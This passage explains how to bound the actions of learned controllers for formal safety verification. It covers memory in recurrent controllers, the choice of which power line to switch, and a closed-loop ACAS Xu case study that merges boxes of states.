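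The cascade model can recover much of this information by treating m as another state variable. If m was 0 before the fault and the deviation has been −0.2 Hz ever since, m moves gradually from 0 toward −0.2. After any number of updates, the action is between −8 and −0.8 MW, so the battery must be discharging. These bounds hold even if a round has no fixed length.

A recurrent neural network may have hundreds of memory values, which makes it much harder to find the combinations that real histories can produce. Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem. Most existing methods either consider a single step or unroll the network over a fixed number of steps. Standard enclosures of the memory can include combinations that no history could produce. The resulting bound is still sound, but it may be too wide to be useful. Transformers are also difficult to bound because they take histories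 of varying length and use operations that aren't piecewise linear.

Several learned controllers may also coordinate. When each one acts on its own observations and memory, an analyst can bound them separately, but Marzari and colleagues do not settle when separate checks are enough to prove the whole group safe. If controllers exchange messages, each message is another input, and the input region must cover every message that could arrive.

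### Choosing which line to switch

A numerical range means little when the controller chooses from a list of commands. If "do nothing" is command 1, "open line A" is command 2 and "open line B" is command 3, a range from 1 to 3 includes opening line A even if the controller would never do that. The envelope should instead be a set of possible commands, as for Liu and Tian's controller. The full list of permitted commands is always a valid fallback.

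Many such controllers calculate a score for each command and choose the lowest. Suppose that a tool bounds the scores over some region as follows:

- do nothing: 0.2 to 0.5
- open line A: 0.4 to 0.9
- open line B: 0.6 to 0.8

The controller can't choose to open line B, because doing nothing always scores lower. The tool can't rule out opening line A from the score ranges alone, because its range overlaps the range for doing nothing. Both scores depend on the same state, so the tool can get a tighter envelope by bounding their difference. If the score for opening line A is always at least 0.1 above the score for doing nothing, the envelope contains only "do nothing". When two scores are almost equal, a rounding error can change the command, so the tool should exclude a command only if the difference exceeds the possible rounding error.

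Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, applied this kind of analysis to ACAS Xu in a closed loop. The controller chooses one of five turn commands every second, and the previous command determines which of five networks it uses next. This is a simple form of memory. The method handles it by pairing each box of aircraft states with the command in force:

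1. Select the network for that command and bound its scores over the box.
2. List every command that could have the lowest score.
3. Move the aircraft forward for one second under the old command, since the new one takes effect only at the next period.
4. Pair the resulting box with each command on the list.

With five possible commands at every step, one starting box could lead to 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, boxes after 20 seconds. To prevent this, the method merges boxes whenever their number exceeds a limit, which loses some precision. It merges only nearby boxes that share a command.

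Clavière and colleagues divided the starting states into 198,764 cells and split the difficult ones further. In about 12 days of computation, they proved that the aircraft avoided a collision from 90.3% of the starting states. They suggest that a monitor could switch to a more robust controller when an encounter begins in one of the remaining states.

A cascade model can pair states with commands in the same way, but merging branches is harder when the commands switch lines. Opening line A produces a different grid from opening line B, so the model can merge branches only if they have the same lines in service.
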